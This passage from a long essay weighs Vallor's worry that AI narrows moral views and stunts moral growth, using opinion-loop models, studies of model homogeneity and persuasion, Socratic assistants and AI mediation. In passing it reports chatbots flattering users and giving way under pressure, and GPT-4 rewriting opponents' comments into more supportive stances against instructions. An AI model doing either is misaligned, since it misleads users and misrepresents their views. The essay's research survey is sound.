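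Imagine following one unit of confidence round the loop. When the AI announces it, each of the *N* − 1 people becomes more confident by λ₂. The AI then takes back λ₁ of that from each of them, so the unit returns as (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the echo dies away and beliefs settle on the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows on every trip, and beliefs settle on a falsehood. With 100 people and one AI, a small difference in trust is enough to cross the line:

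| Trust each way | After one trip | After ten trips | Beliefs settle on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 100 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64 | 0.01 | the truth |
| 0.12 | 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44 | 38 | a falsehood |

New measurements keep coming in, but at a steady rate, so an echo that grows by 44% on every trip soon swamps them.

A "falsehood" here may be a very small error, because any estimate that is slightly off counts as false. In the 0.12 case, if the AI makes no measurements of its own, the equations imply a final belief about as accurate as the average of everyone's first eleven measurements. There are 1,100 of these in total, so the error will usually be small. But later measurements make almost no difference. This is the part of the result that should worry Vallor, because a group that stops learning early keeps the mistakes it had at that point. If nobody had yet asked the people harmed by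 some practice, their answers would come too late to make much difference to what the group believes.

The model makes several assumptions that are doubtful for morality. The first is that there is a true number to find. Many philosophers think moral questions have true answers, and in their view a society can lock in a moral falsehood much as it can a factual one. If there are no moral truths, a society can't make that mistake, but its people could still stop responding to new experience, which most of us would also regret. Some moral questions also have several acceptable answers. There is more than one decent way to tell a colleague that his proposal is weak, and if everybody used the same one, something would be lost even though nobody believed anything false.

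Another assumption is that people's errors are random and independent, so they tend to cancel out when the AI pools them. But slaveholders' errors about slavery nearly all ran in the same direction, so pooling their opinions would have produced a wrong answer with high confidence, with or without a loop.

It is also unclear which side of the threshold real chatbots are on. If 100 million users each trust an AI at 0.1, the product passes 1 once the AI's trust in each user passes one in ten million. Its actual trust could be below even that low level, because a developer who learns from so many people gives each of them very little weight. Qiu and colleagues point out that people also tend to trust individual opinions less as a group grows. The model includes people's own measurements but leaves out other things that could pull beliefs back towards the truth, such as fact-checking by users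 or training on answers that a program can check. It also assumes that people don't know about the loop, whereas a manager who knows that the chatbot learned from managers can discount its advice.

### A simulated society and a year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in words, using 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to play the people. Each started with an opinion from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. Another copy played an authority. In each round, the authority read all the opinions and announced a combined view, and the people then revised their own. One of the four topics was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the American Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring when she was ill. Opinions on this topic began in two camps, but after 200 rounds nearly all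 were close to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On every topic, the group ended near one extreme or the other.

This shows that the loop can produce agreement, but the set-up made agreement more likely. The agents were all the same model, were told how far to trust the authority, and received no new evidence in 200 rounds. The direction of the result seems to depend on such choices. In another simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), adding an AI told to be neutral weakened the echo chambers in like-minded groups and moved extreme opinions towards the middle. An AI that tailored its contributions to a participant's profile had more influence than the neutral one.

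To study real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. Their main measure of variety is high when two concepts picked at random tend to be far apart in the tree. They were most interested in the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected to morality, politics or religion.

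Over the year, variety among these value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, variety fell for both models. The researchers considered whether users had moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but thought this wouldn't explain such a large difference in value-laden topics.

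Qiu and colleagues also looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, which would have learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend in the variety of value-laden concepts turned downwards at all three. Among the most active 1% of users, version switches were associated with lower variety in all six analyses, though only two were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't sure what caused the drops. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, so people may have found different uses for it.

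The study has a deeper limitation as a test of Vallor's premise, because it measures the variety of topics people discuss, not the variety of their views. A request for help defending the death penalty and a request for help attacking it are both about the death penalty. A society that agrees about three hundred topics could therefore appear less narrow than one bitterly divided over three.

### How alike the models' answers are

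If different models give different advice, a society that uses several of them has some protection against the loop. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much models' answers differ. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They then scored pairs of answers for similarity of meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models gave exactly the same one, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The match is a little less surprising because both models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

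Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity score means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are naturally very low. But a metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief have a similarity of about 0.7 because both are short metaphors about time. Depending on how the critics identified different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

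The original study also had no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how often they would make it in the same test. The critics tried to find out by paying people online to write metaphors, but dropped the attempt because they suspected AI had written most of the answers.

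*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does include a human comparison, and its subject is closer to Vallor's. The researchers took 195 *New York Times* debates, for which invited writers had written a total of 1,039 short essays on contested questions, and had five leading models write essays on the same questions. Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models typically answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same, while others argued that standards of hygiene vary between cultures, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

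The gap is probably smaller in ordinary life, because newspapers choose contributors who will disagree, while nine friends at dinner might well have agreed with the models. The researchers also compared only each model's most typical argument, which left out any unusual ones. When they asked for a varied set of essays instead, the share of unique arguments rose to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model, and many of the arguments were ones that none of the human writers had made.

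The models were less good at producing the same arguments as the human writers. Even with that request, a typical model produced only about half of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several writers had made but 67.8% of those that only one writer had made. This matters for moral growth because a new moral claim usually starts with very few supporters. For example, the view that animals' suffering should count in deciding what to eat was once unusual.

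The models' own values may also be close together. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) maps people and models by the values they favour, and finds the models clustered near the edge, closer to one another than the members of any human population are. The map reduces ten scores to two dimensions, which can make a cluster look tighter than it is. Even so, someone who asks three chatbots about a moral question is probably not getting three independent opinions.

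### Whether people follow

Similar answers narrow a society's values only if people absorb them, and there is good evidence that people absorb their style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people in India and the United States write about their own cultures, with or without suggestions from an AI. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing and also changed what they wrote about. The suggestions saved the American participants more time than the Indian participants.

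Values seem harder to shift. For *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to leave a city one's partner likes for a better-paid job. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary. After each dilemma, everyone filled in a questionnaire about their values.

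People who had talked to any of the three models gave more weight to personal goals, such as achievement, relative to social ones than people who had only read the summary. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

The researchers found no sign that people's rankings of values, or their advice, had become more alike. If everyone's views shift by the same amount in the same direction, they remain as different from one another as before. On one measure, people did become more alike by the end, differing less in how strongly they put some values ahead of others. With 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest convergence. A shift that fades within the hour might not fade for someone who has such conversations every day, but nobody has tested this.

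A chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements can have longer-lasting effects. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager's promotion of an incompetent relative. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to lower any rating above 5 and raise any below it. Ratings that began at an average of 7.5 fell to 7.0 after the conversation and 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings that began at 3.2 rose to 4.4 and then 4.7. Discussions with a neutral chatbot, which avoided moral topics, changed nothing. Because the chatbot was told to push every rating towards the middle, the experiment shows that a chatbot could narrow a group's moral judgements, but not that ordinary chatbots do. An assistant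 that flatters its users would tend to do the opposite, since it confirms each user's own opinion.

AI can also make a group's ideas more varied. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), participants submitted their own ideas after seeing few, many or no ideas written by AI. Ideas from groups that had seen many differed more from one another than ideas from groups that had seen none. Among people who knew which ideas came from AI, the effect size was 0.31, meaning that a pair of their ideas differed more than a pair from the comparison group about 65% of the time. Groups with low exposure showed a much smaller increase or none. The study tested creative ideas rather than moral ones, but it suggests that more exposure to AI doesn't always reduce variety.

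There is therefore strong evidence that models' answers are less varied than those of a panel of human writers, and that people's writing moves towards what models suggest. The evidence that this narrows a society's values is weak, because no experiment has shown that ordinary use makes people's moral views converge for longer than a few minutes.

### When agreement is an improvement

If such convergence occurred, it might not be a loss. Most countries once had people who defended slavery in public. Almost nobody does now, and that narrowing of opinion is one of the clearest examples of moral progress.

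A simple measure of variety is the chance that two people picked at random disagree. Suppose that 95% of a country accepts slavery and 5% rejects it. The chance of disagreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. It rises to 50% when opinion is evenly split, then falls back to 9.5% when 95% reject slavery. The measure therefore can't distinguish the country before abolition from the country after it. A drop in variety could mean either that the last defenders of slavery are giving up their view or that the first abolitionists are giving up theirs.

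Mill, who is usually cited in favour of variety, accepted this. He wrote in *On Liberty* that as people improve, the number of undisputed doctrines will keep growing, and that this number is almost a measure of their well-being. But he worried that people who never have to defend a true belief forget the reasons for it. Someone whose only reason for thinking slavery wrong is that everyone says so may not recognise the same wrong in a labour contract that stops a migrant worker from quitting.

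Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025), in *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, provide a case that is harder to judge than slavery. People in India and the United States wrote comments on hostile online threads about same-sex marriage and Islam, and GPT-4 rewrote them to be constructive. The researchers then labelled the value behind each part of every comment. These are the values whose shares changed significantly:

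| Value | Original comments | GPT-4's versions |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 18.2% | 10.6% |
| Tradition | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Conformity | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Benevolence | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| Universalism (equality and social justice) | 29.6% | 42.7% |

When GPT-4 changed the values in comments by opponents of same-sex marriage or Islam, it also made the stance more neutral or supportive 91% of the time, even though its instructions stated the writer's position. One Indian participant wrote that gay marriage shouldn't be legal because marriage is for having children. GPT-4 rewrote the comment to say that many heterosexual couples have no children and that legalisation wouldn't necessarily affect India's culture.

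Many readers will prefer the second comment, and may think a society where people wrote such things would be better. But the writer hasn't changed his mind, and he may not have noticed the argument about childless couples, let alone answered it. By contrast, at least some of the people who gave up defending slavery had lost an argument. When Shahid and colleagues showed pairs of comments to other people, Americans who supported same-sex marriage said the AI's version was closer to their values 68% of the time, while opponents chose the human version 57% of the time. If a website rewrote every comment like this, its users would appear to agree more than they do, and opponents of same-sex marriage would have reason to feel cheated.

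Economists can assess agreement without treating it as good or bad in itself. In the model Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues present in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), each person starts with one piece of evidence and keeps revising her belief towards those of the people she listens to. Everyone ends up in complete agreement, with or without an AI. The economists measure how far this shared belief is from the average of all the original evidence, which is the best estimate available.

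Suppose four people are estimating a number, and their evidence points to 2, 2, 2 and 10, which average 4. If the first three listen mostly to one another, so that the fourth has only 10% of the influence, all four will settle on 2.8. An AI that learns mainly from the first three will pull the group closer to 2, while one that gives the fourth more weight could bring it to 4. The four people end up agreeing in every case, but only 4 gives each person's evidence equal weight.

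Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if a single AI for the whole population updates too quickly on beliefs it has already influenced, no way of weighting people reliably improves learning across different kinds of society. If it updates slowly enough, some weightings do. Separate systems that each learn from one community or about one topic improve learning in all the cases the paper considers, even with fast updating. This suggests that Vallor has as much reason to worry about how few systems there are, and how quickly they update on beliefs they have influenced, as about the age of their data.

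The average is a poor target for morality, however, because it treats everyone's evidence as equally good. An enslaved person knew things about slavery that a London merchant who had never seen a plantation did not. But we can still compare a moral consensus with the evidence that went into it. Before 1975, people widely agreed that women like Carmita Wood left their jobs for personal reasons, but they had taken almost no account of what those women knew.

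A measure of lost moral growth would therefore have to track how people's views respond to reasons and experience, not just whether they change. The participants in Hong Kong became stricter or more lenient depending on the chatbot's instructions, and people who can be persuaded of anything aren't growing morally. The measure would have to test whether good reasons persuade people more than bad ones do, and whether a claim that begins with a few people, such as those harmed by a practice, can reach everyone else.

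Researchers could test this by randomly encouraging some people to use AI for moral questions over a year or two, then giving everyone a mix of sound and unsound arguments about questions they hadn't considered. If heavy users had become worse at telling the two apart, or less willing to change their minds when an argument was sound, that would be evidence of lost moral growth, even if their opinions were as varied as ever. The researchers would need arguments whose quality isn't in dispute, so the unsound ones could rest on a false factual claim or contradict themselves. That would leave out the hardest cases, where people disagree about what counts as a good reason.

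## Can AI help people grow morally?

In an experiment like that, the heavy users might do better than everyone else. Someone who has argued about a hundred moral questions with a program trained on a great deal of writing could get better at spotting bad arguments, much as chess players improve by playing against computers. Vallor doesn't rule this out. She said on the podcast The Good Robot that her book is about relating to AI mirrors "in a much wiser way", not about breaking them, and she has several suggestions for how to do that.

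### Prudentia's mirror

Vallor's image for using AI wisely is Prudentia, the Roman figure of practical wisdom, whom artists often show holding a mirror that points behind her. Unlike Narcissus, who can't look away from his reflection in the pool, Prudentia glances back at where she has been while she decides where to go next. Smith and Bakiner explain that Vallor likes the image because Prudentia selects what to learn from the past and also examines herself.

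Vallor writes that "learning from experience is not the same as repeating it". The reviewer for Comment agrees but complains that she never explains how to tell the two apart.

Amazon's abandoned hiring program repeated recruiters' past decisions when it ranked applicants. But the low marks it gave for a women's chess club were also evidence of bias that the recruiters would probably have denied. A company can use the same output to reject an applicant or to ask why it keeps rejecting people like her. This suggests that the difference between Narcissus and Prudentia lies mostly in what people do after they look in the mirror, though a company that would rather not know about its bias can avoid examining the output at all.

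Exposing unfair patterns is one of several good uses that Vallor accepts. Story also mentions spreading scientific knowledge and connecting people who need help with people who can give it. In her book, Vallor describes a program that matches suicidal callers with volunteer counsellors. The volunteer still has the conversation, which is the part that takes moral skill. Vallor generally prefers AI that does what people can't over AI that imitates them, because "we already have people to be people".

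Vallor wants designers to value care, restraint and repair. She says in a podcast interview that human babies die without years of care, and that the earliest technologies were ways to feed, shelter and warm them. In the 2000s, engineers expected to build robots that would lift patients and steady them as they walked. Those robots still hadn't arrived when she gave the interview, but therapy chatbots had. She would rather have machines do the lifting and leave the talking to people.

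Vallor thinks people should have a reason before they hand a task to AI, and should ask, "If I can do it myself, why am I not doing it myself?" But when a student at her lecture asked whether AI could help make university teaching less centred on Europe, she said yes, with a warning. A lecturer could ask a model what her reading list leaves out, then decide which of the suggestions belong on it. If she asked for a finished replacement instead, the model would supply one with a plausible paragraph on why the change matters, and she might never think about the matter at all.

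Vallor's proposals for repair are her vaguest. She says AI has a vital role in restoring what people have damaged, but the reviewer for *Comment* points out that she gives no example.

### What AI adds to memoir, history and ritual

Story argues that if AI is a mirror, it belongs with other things people use to look at themselves and their past, such as rituals, oral traditions, history and art. Each has its own strengths. A memoir, for example, can show how events felt to someone who lived through them, which a chronicle can't. He quotes the memoirist Mary Karr, who thinks nobody can choose freely without understanding how she is "being internally yanked around" by her past. Story complains that Vallor spends too little time on what AI in particular could contribute.

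AI could help by searching records that are too long or too dull for anyone to read. A woman who believes she puts her family first could have a program go through last year's messages. It might find that she cancelled on her sister six times and never on her boss. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* argues for personalised models of this sort, starting from the fact that people's values keep changing and that people often don't recognise the values they hold.

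Unlike a memoir, AI can also answer questions. The woman can ask a model how the year might have looked to her sister. The answer will be a guess, but it may be a better guess than her own, because she has reasons not to think about her sister's side.

But a memoirist has to decide which events mattered and why, and much of the self-knowledge comes from deciding. The program's count doesn't make those decisions for her, and it could even mislead her if her sister was the one who kept asking to postpone. Fernandez observes that time alone with an AI can enrich time with other people, but here it would do so only if she rang her sister.

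### Verdicts or questions

Philosophers have proposed several kinds of AI to make people morally better. At one extreme, according to *AI Moral Enhancement*, Eric Dietrich argues that machines will be so much more moral than us that humans ought to choose extinction and leave them the planet, which would end human moral growth.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose something milder. They note that people often fail to meet their own standards. Someone who wants to recycle her cup may not know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up. Their adviser would first learn her values, asking questions if she couldn't state them. It would then gather the facts and rank her options by how well they fit those values. They model it on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every relevant fact and is impartial, unemotional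 and consistent. Unlike Firth's judge, the adviser would apply the user's own principles, within basic limits such as never advising anyone to steal.

The user of such an adviser practises choosing her values at the start and accepting or rejecting the advice at the end. That is enough for deciding about the cup, since she loses little by not studying waste collection, but it leaves out nearly everything she needs to learn when writing to a friend she has hurt. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, objects that the user needn't understand how the advice follows from her values, so without the adviser she would make the same decisions as before. He adds that Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, who defend a similar system, admit that it might encourage deference more than deep reflection.

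Giubilini and Savulescu reply that surprising advice makes people think. Suppose a man tells the adviser that he is a utilitarian, and it advises him to give half his income to charity. He can decide to give a third, or conclude that he isn't a utilitarian after all. Either way he has compared his principles with his judgements, which is a real moral exercise. But he does this only when the advice surprises him, and an adviser that fits him better will surprise him less often.

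Adding reasons to an AI's moral verdicts may not help much. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,269 people on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Some read advice with an argument and others read advice without one, and both kinds moved people's judgements. If people don't need the argument to be persuaded, they have little reason to examine it.

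Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant instead, which Lara later developed under the name SocrAI. The user first gives a tentative answer to a moral question. The assistant then asks about her facts, concepts and logic, and about what the main ethical theories imply, and she defends her answer or revises it. Lara also wants the assistant to warn the user when her physical or mental state might be affecting her judgement, and to use virtual reality to help her imagine how other people think and feel.

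Suppose the woman with the weak proposal in her inbox tells the assistant that she'll write "I enjoyed reading it" because the truth would hurt her colleague. The assistant might ask how she knows that, whether he plans to show the proposal to anyone else, and whether she would want to be told. She then practises giving reasons and finding the gaps in them, which is far more practice than the adviser gives her, but she still doesn't practise telling him. She also had to notice a moral question before she opened the assistant. An email program that showed her "Did you enjoy reading it?" before it sent the reply would reach her at a better moment, but most people would soon turn it off.

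Lara wants the assistant to be neutral about values, so that users reach their own conclusions. This protects their freedom, but it might leave a mistaken moral view unchanged. A man in 1800 who believed that a husband ought to have authority over his wife could have had clear concepts, accurate facts and consistent beliefs. The assistant could help him imagine his wife's experience, but Lara means only that he would understand it, not that he would want to relieve any suffering. After using the assistant, he might just defend the same view more articulately.

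### What trials of questioning tools measure

Researchers have begun to test AI tools that question their users, mostly on essays and personal decisions. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes an experiment in school classes. The researchers randomly assigned students to an ordinary educational chatbot or to MAIKE, which diagnoses weaknesses in an argument and asks critical questions about them. Both chatbots ran on the same language model and looked the same on screen. Students wrote an essay alone for about 30 minutes, revised it with their chatbot for about an hour, and then filled in a questionnaire.

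This is a good way to find out whether structured questioning leads to better revisions than general help, but it can't show whether the students now argue better by themselves, because they revised the essay with the chatbot in front of them. In *Reflecti-Mate* (2026), people facing an important decision also wrote down their thoughts alone first, then reflected further with one of two assistants and rated how well the assistant had deepened their thinking. To detect moral upskilling, researchers would have to give participants an unaided task at the end as well as at the start.

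*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) has users compare two chatbots by saying, for example, which one challenged them more. These ratings are a weak substitute for testing whether users can spot fallacies, because a person can feel challenged and still fall for a straw man argument afterwards.

The experiments that do measure change over time fit Lara's view poorly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai's chatbots were instructed not to recommend anything but still shifted people's values for a short while, so an assistant that gives no verdicts isn't automatically neutral. Teng and colleagues still found effects after two weeks in the 47 people who returned, but their chatbot was instructed to change moral judgements. The longest-lasting result comes from a study of factual beliefs, *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello,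 Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which GPT-4 argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average after a short conversation, and it was no higher two months later.

So the lasting effects are changes of opinion, and they come from chatbots that argued for a conclusion. The conspiracy study comes closest to showing a wider improvement, because people also became less confident in conspiracy theories that the chatbot hadn't mentioned. They may have become better judges of evidence, or only more skeptical of conspiracy theories. Nobody has yet shown whether months of Socratic questioning by an AI make people wiser.

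### Drafting common ground

Moral disagreements usually involve other people, whereas SocrAI's user thinks alone with a machine. Tessler et al. (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator named the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. They recruited 5,734 people in the UK to discuss subjects such as immigration, climate change and universal childcare. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* describes the procedure. Each person wrote an opinion, and the AI turned the group's opinions into several possible group statements. The members ranked and criticised the statements, the AI revised them, and the members picked a winner in a final ranking.

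Participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators, though only a little over 56% preferred them, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups became less divided after the AI's mediation, but groups whose members only shared their opinions did not. This compares views before and after the deliberation, so it doesn't show whether anyone still held the new view a month later.

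The mediator uses one model to write statements and another to predict how strongly each member will endorse them. Suppose three of five flatmates want a cleaning rota. A draft that calls for a rota might get predicted scores of 9, 9, 9, 2 and 2 out of 10, an average of 6.2. A draft that says everyone should do a fair share might get 7 from each of them. A system that simply chose the highest average would pick the second draft, which everyone can accept because it doesn't say what a fair share is. (The figures are invented, and the real scoring is more elaborate.) In the round of criticism, the flatmates can object that the statement settles nothing.

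*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a deeper objection from the critic Volpe, who argues that Habermas never meant discussion to aim at consensus. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes common ground more modestly, as claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. A mediator could also report where the group agrees and disagrees. The flatmates might learn that they all want fairness but disagree about whether cooking counts, and they could then at least argue about that.

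People who use the mediator practise stating a view for others to read and judging whether a statement is fair to those who disagree. But the AI does the hardest part, finding words that an opponent can accept. This skill is a large part of civility, one of the virtues on Vallor's list. Members of a group who wanted to practise it could take turns writing a draft before seeing the AI's.

### Can a model be a partner in reasoning?

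In all three designs, people reason with a system that, in Vallor's opinion, doesn't reason. Her evidence is that models make up their reasons after the fact. Hudson has replied that models can justify what they say, which is what Sellars required. Hudson also thinks a system designed for conversation might take part in reasoning, though one that issues unexplained verdicts can't.

Another problem is that Vallor's point about invented reasons may apply to people too. Giubilini and Savulescu cite psychological research in which people reach moral judgements by intuition and think of the reasons afterwards. Nobody can inspect her own brain to check whether her stated reasons led to her judgement. If giving reasons after the fact excluded a speaker from the space of reasons, most people would be excluded.

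Vallor could give a better reply by drawing on Robert Brandom, a philosopher who developed Sellars's idea. For Brandom, to assert something is to commit oneself to it and take responsibility for defending it. Suppose a colleague advises you that an honest reply would be cruel, and you later discover that she sends honest replies to everyone else. You can confront her, and she will have to explain herself or lose some of your trust. A chatbot that praises honesty and then gives way as soon as the user insists, as Fernandez says chatbots tend to, wasn't committed to anything.

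Developers could narrow this gap by training a model to hold its position until somebody gives it a good reason to change, though it would still have no friendship to lose. How much this matters depends on what the user wants to learn. People can judge whether an argument is sound without caring who or what produced it. But they also need to learn to answer for themselves to somebody who may be hurt, remember, or refuse to let the matter drop, whereas they can get away from even the toughest chatbot by closing the window.

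### How far AI should push

Developers have to decide how much a model should resist its users. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill describes a range from an AI that, like a hammer, does whatever its user wants, harmful or not, to one that has goals entirely its own and helps people only when it feels like it. Today's models are already some way from complete obedience, since they refuse or push back if someone asks how to cheat on a partner without getting caught.

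MacAskill would go further and give AI "certain prosocial drives", such as helping users reflect on their values and consider how their choices affect others, but he would not have it promote a particular moral view. He expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI, so designing its character will be like choosing the personality of most of the world's workforce. Wiblin objects that many people find the idea of a model weighing their request against its own plan to improve them creepy, and that they would mind even more if its developers held values they rejected. MacAskill would have AI push only for aims that hardly anyone disputes, and only where users would be glad of it on reflection.

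In Lara's discussion of nudges, some prompt people to think and others work because people don't. Suppose a man asks an AI for a short message declining his brother's invitation. The AI could ask whether he wants to say why he can't come, or it could make the message warmer without telling him. The brother might be equally pleased with either, but only the question gives the sender a chance to practise moral thinking. A policy that made society kinder could therefore still fail to address Vallor's worry about moral growth.

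MacAskill also remarks that absolute rulers are unlikely to think carefully about their values, because such reflection tends to come from dealing with other people. Wiblin adds that people who gain power stop getting the pushback that sharpens their ideas. An assistant that always agrees puts an ordinary user in much the same position. A man who complains to it about his flatmates every evening, for example, gets no pushback from it.

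### Who will pay for questions

Vallor says that using AI to build people's thinking skills "makes nobody a quick buck". She thinks that getting to the answer in fewer steps is what sells. Cheng and colleagues' finding that people preferred the flattering chatbot supports her view. So does Lara's admission that his assistant would appeal mainly to people who already believe in examining their lives, which means that the people who most need its questions are the least likely to ask for them.

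Still, people do pay for things that take effort, such as gym memberships and piano lessons. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that responds to students with hints and questions, so companies will evidently build products like this when customers want to learn. Students can switch the mode off, but exams give them a reason to keep it on, and there is no exam to do the same for someone trying to be a good brother.

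Vallor's remedy is political. She told Sherbini (2023), in *Has technological innovation lost the plot?*, that "society doesn't run on moral heroism" and that AI's problems come from the incentives behind it. She compares existing privacy rules to a game of whack-a-mole because they address each harm after it appears. She wants policies that change what companies gain from, but doesn't say which ones.

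Her reviewers noticed the same gap in the book. Lee says its recommendations sometimes lack concrete institutional or design proposals. Smith and Bakiner say it offers little guidance on governance, though they warn against asking too much of one book. The reviewer for *Comment* is harsher about Vallor's claim that AI has a place in a sustainable future as long as, among other things, people can inspect and contest what it does. He compares this to saying that a war is just if it kills no one. The comparison is a little unfair, since legislators can turn some of her conditions into rules. European law already lets people contest certain fully automated decisions.

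Rules of that kind protect people from bad verdicts, but they don't require anyone to build a tool that asks good questions. Large buyers could encourage such tools without waiting for a law. For example, a hospital buying a program to help nurses practise breaking bad news could base the supplier's pay on how well the nurses did it some months later, without the program, with actors playing the relatives. The supplier would then have little to gain from a program that wrote the nurses' lines for them.
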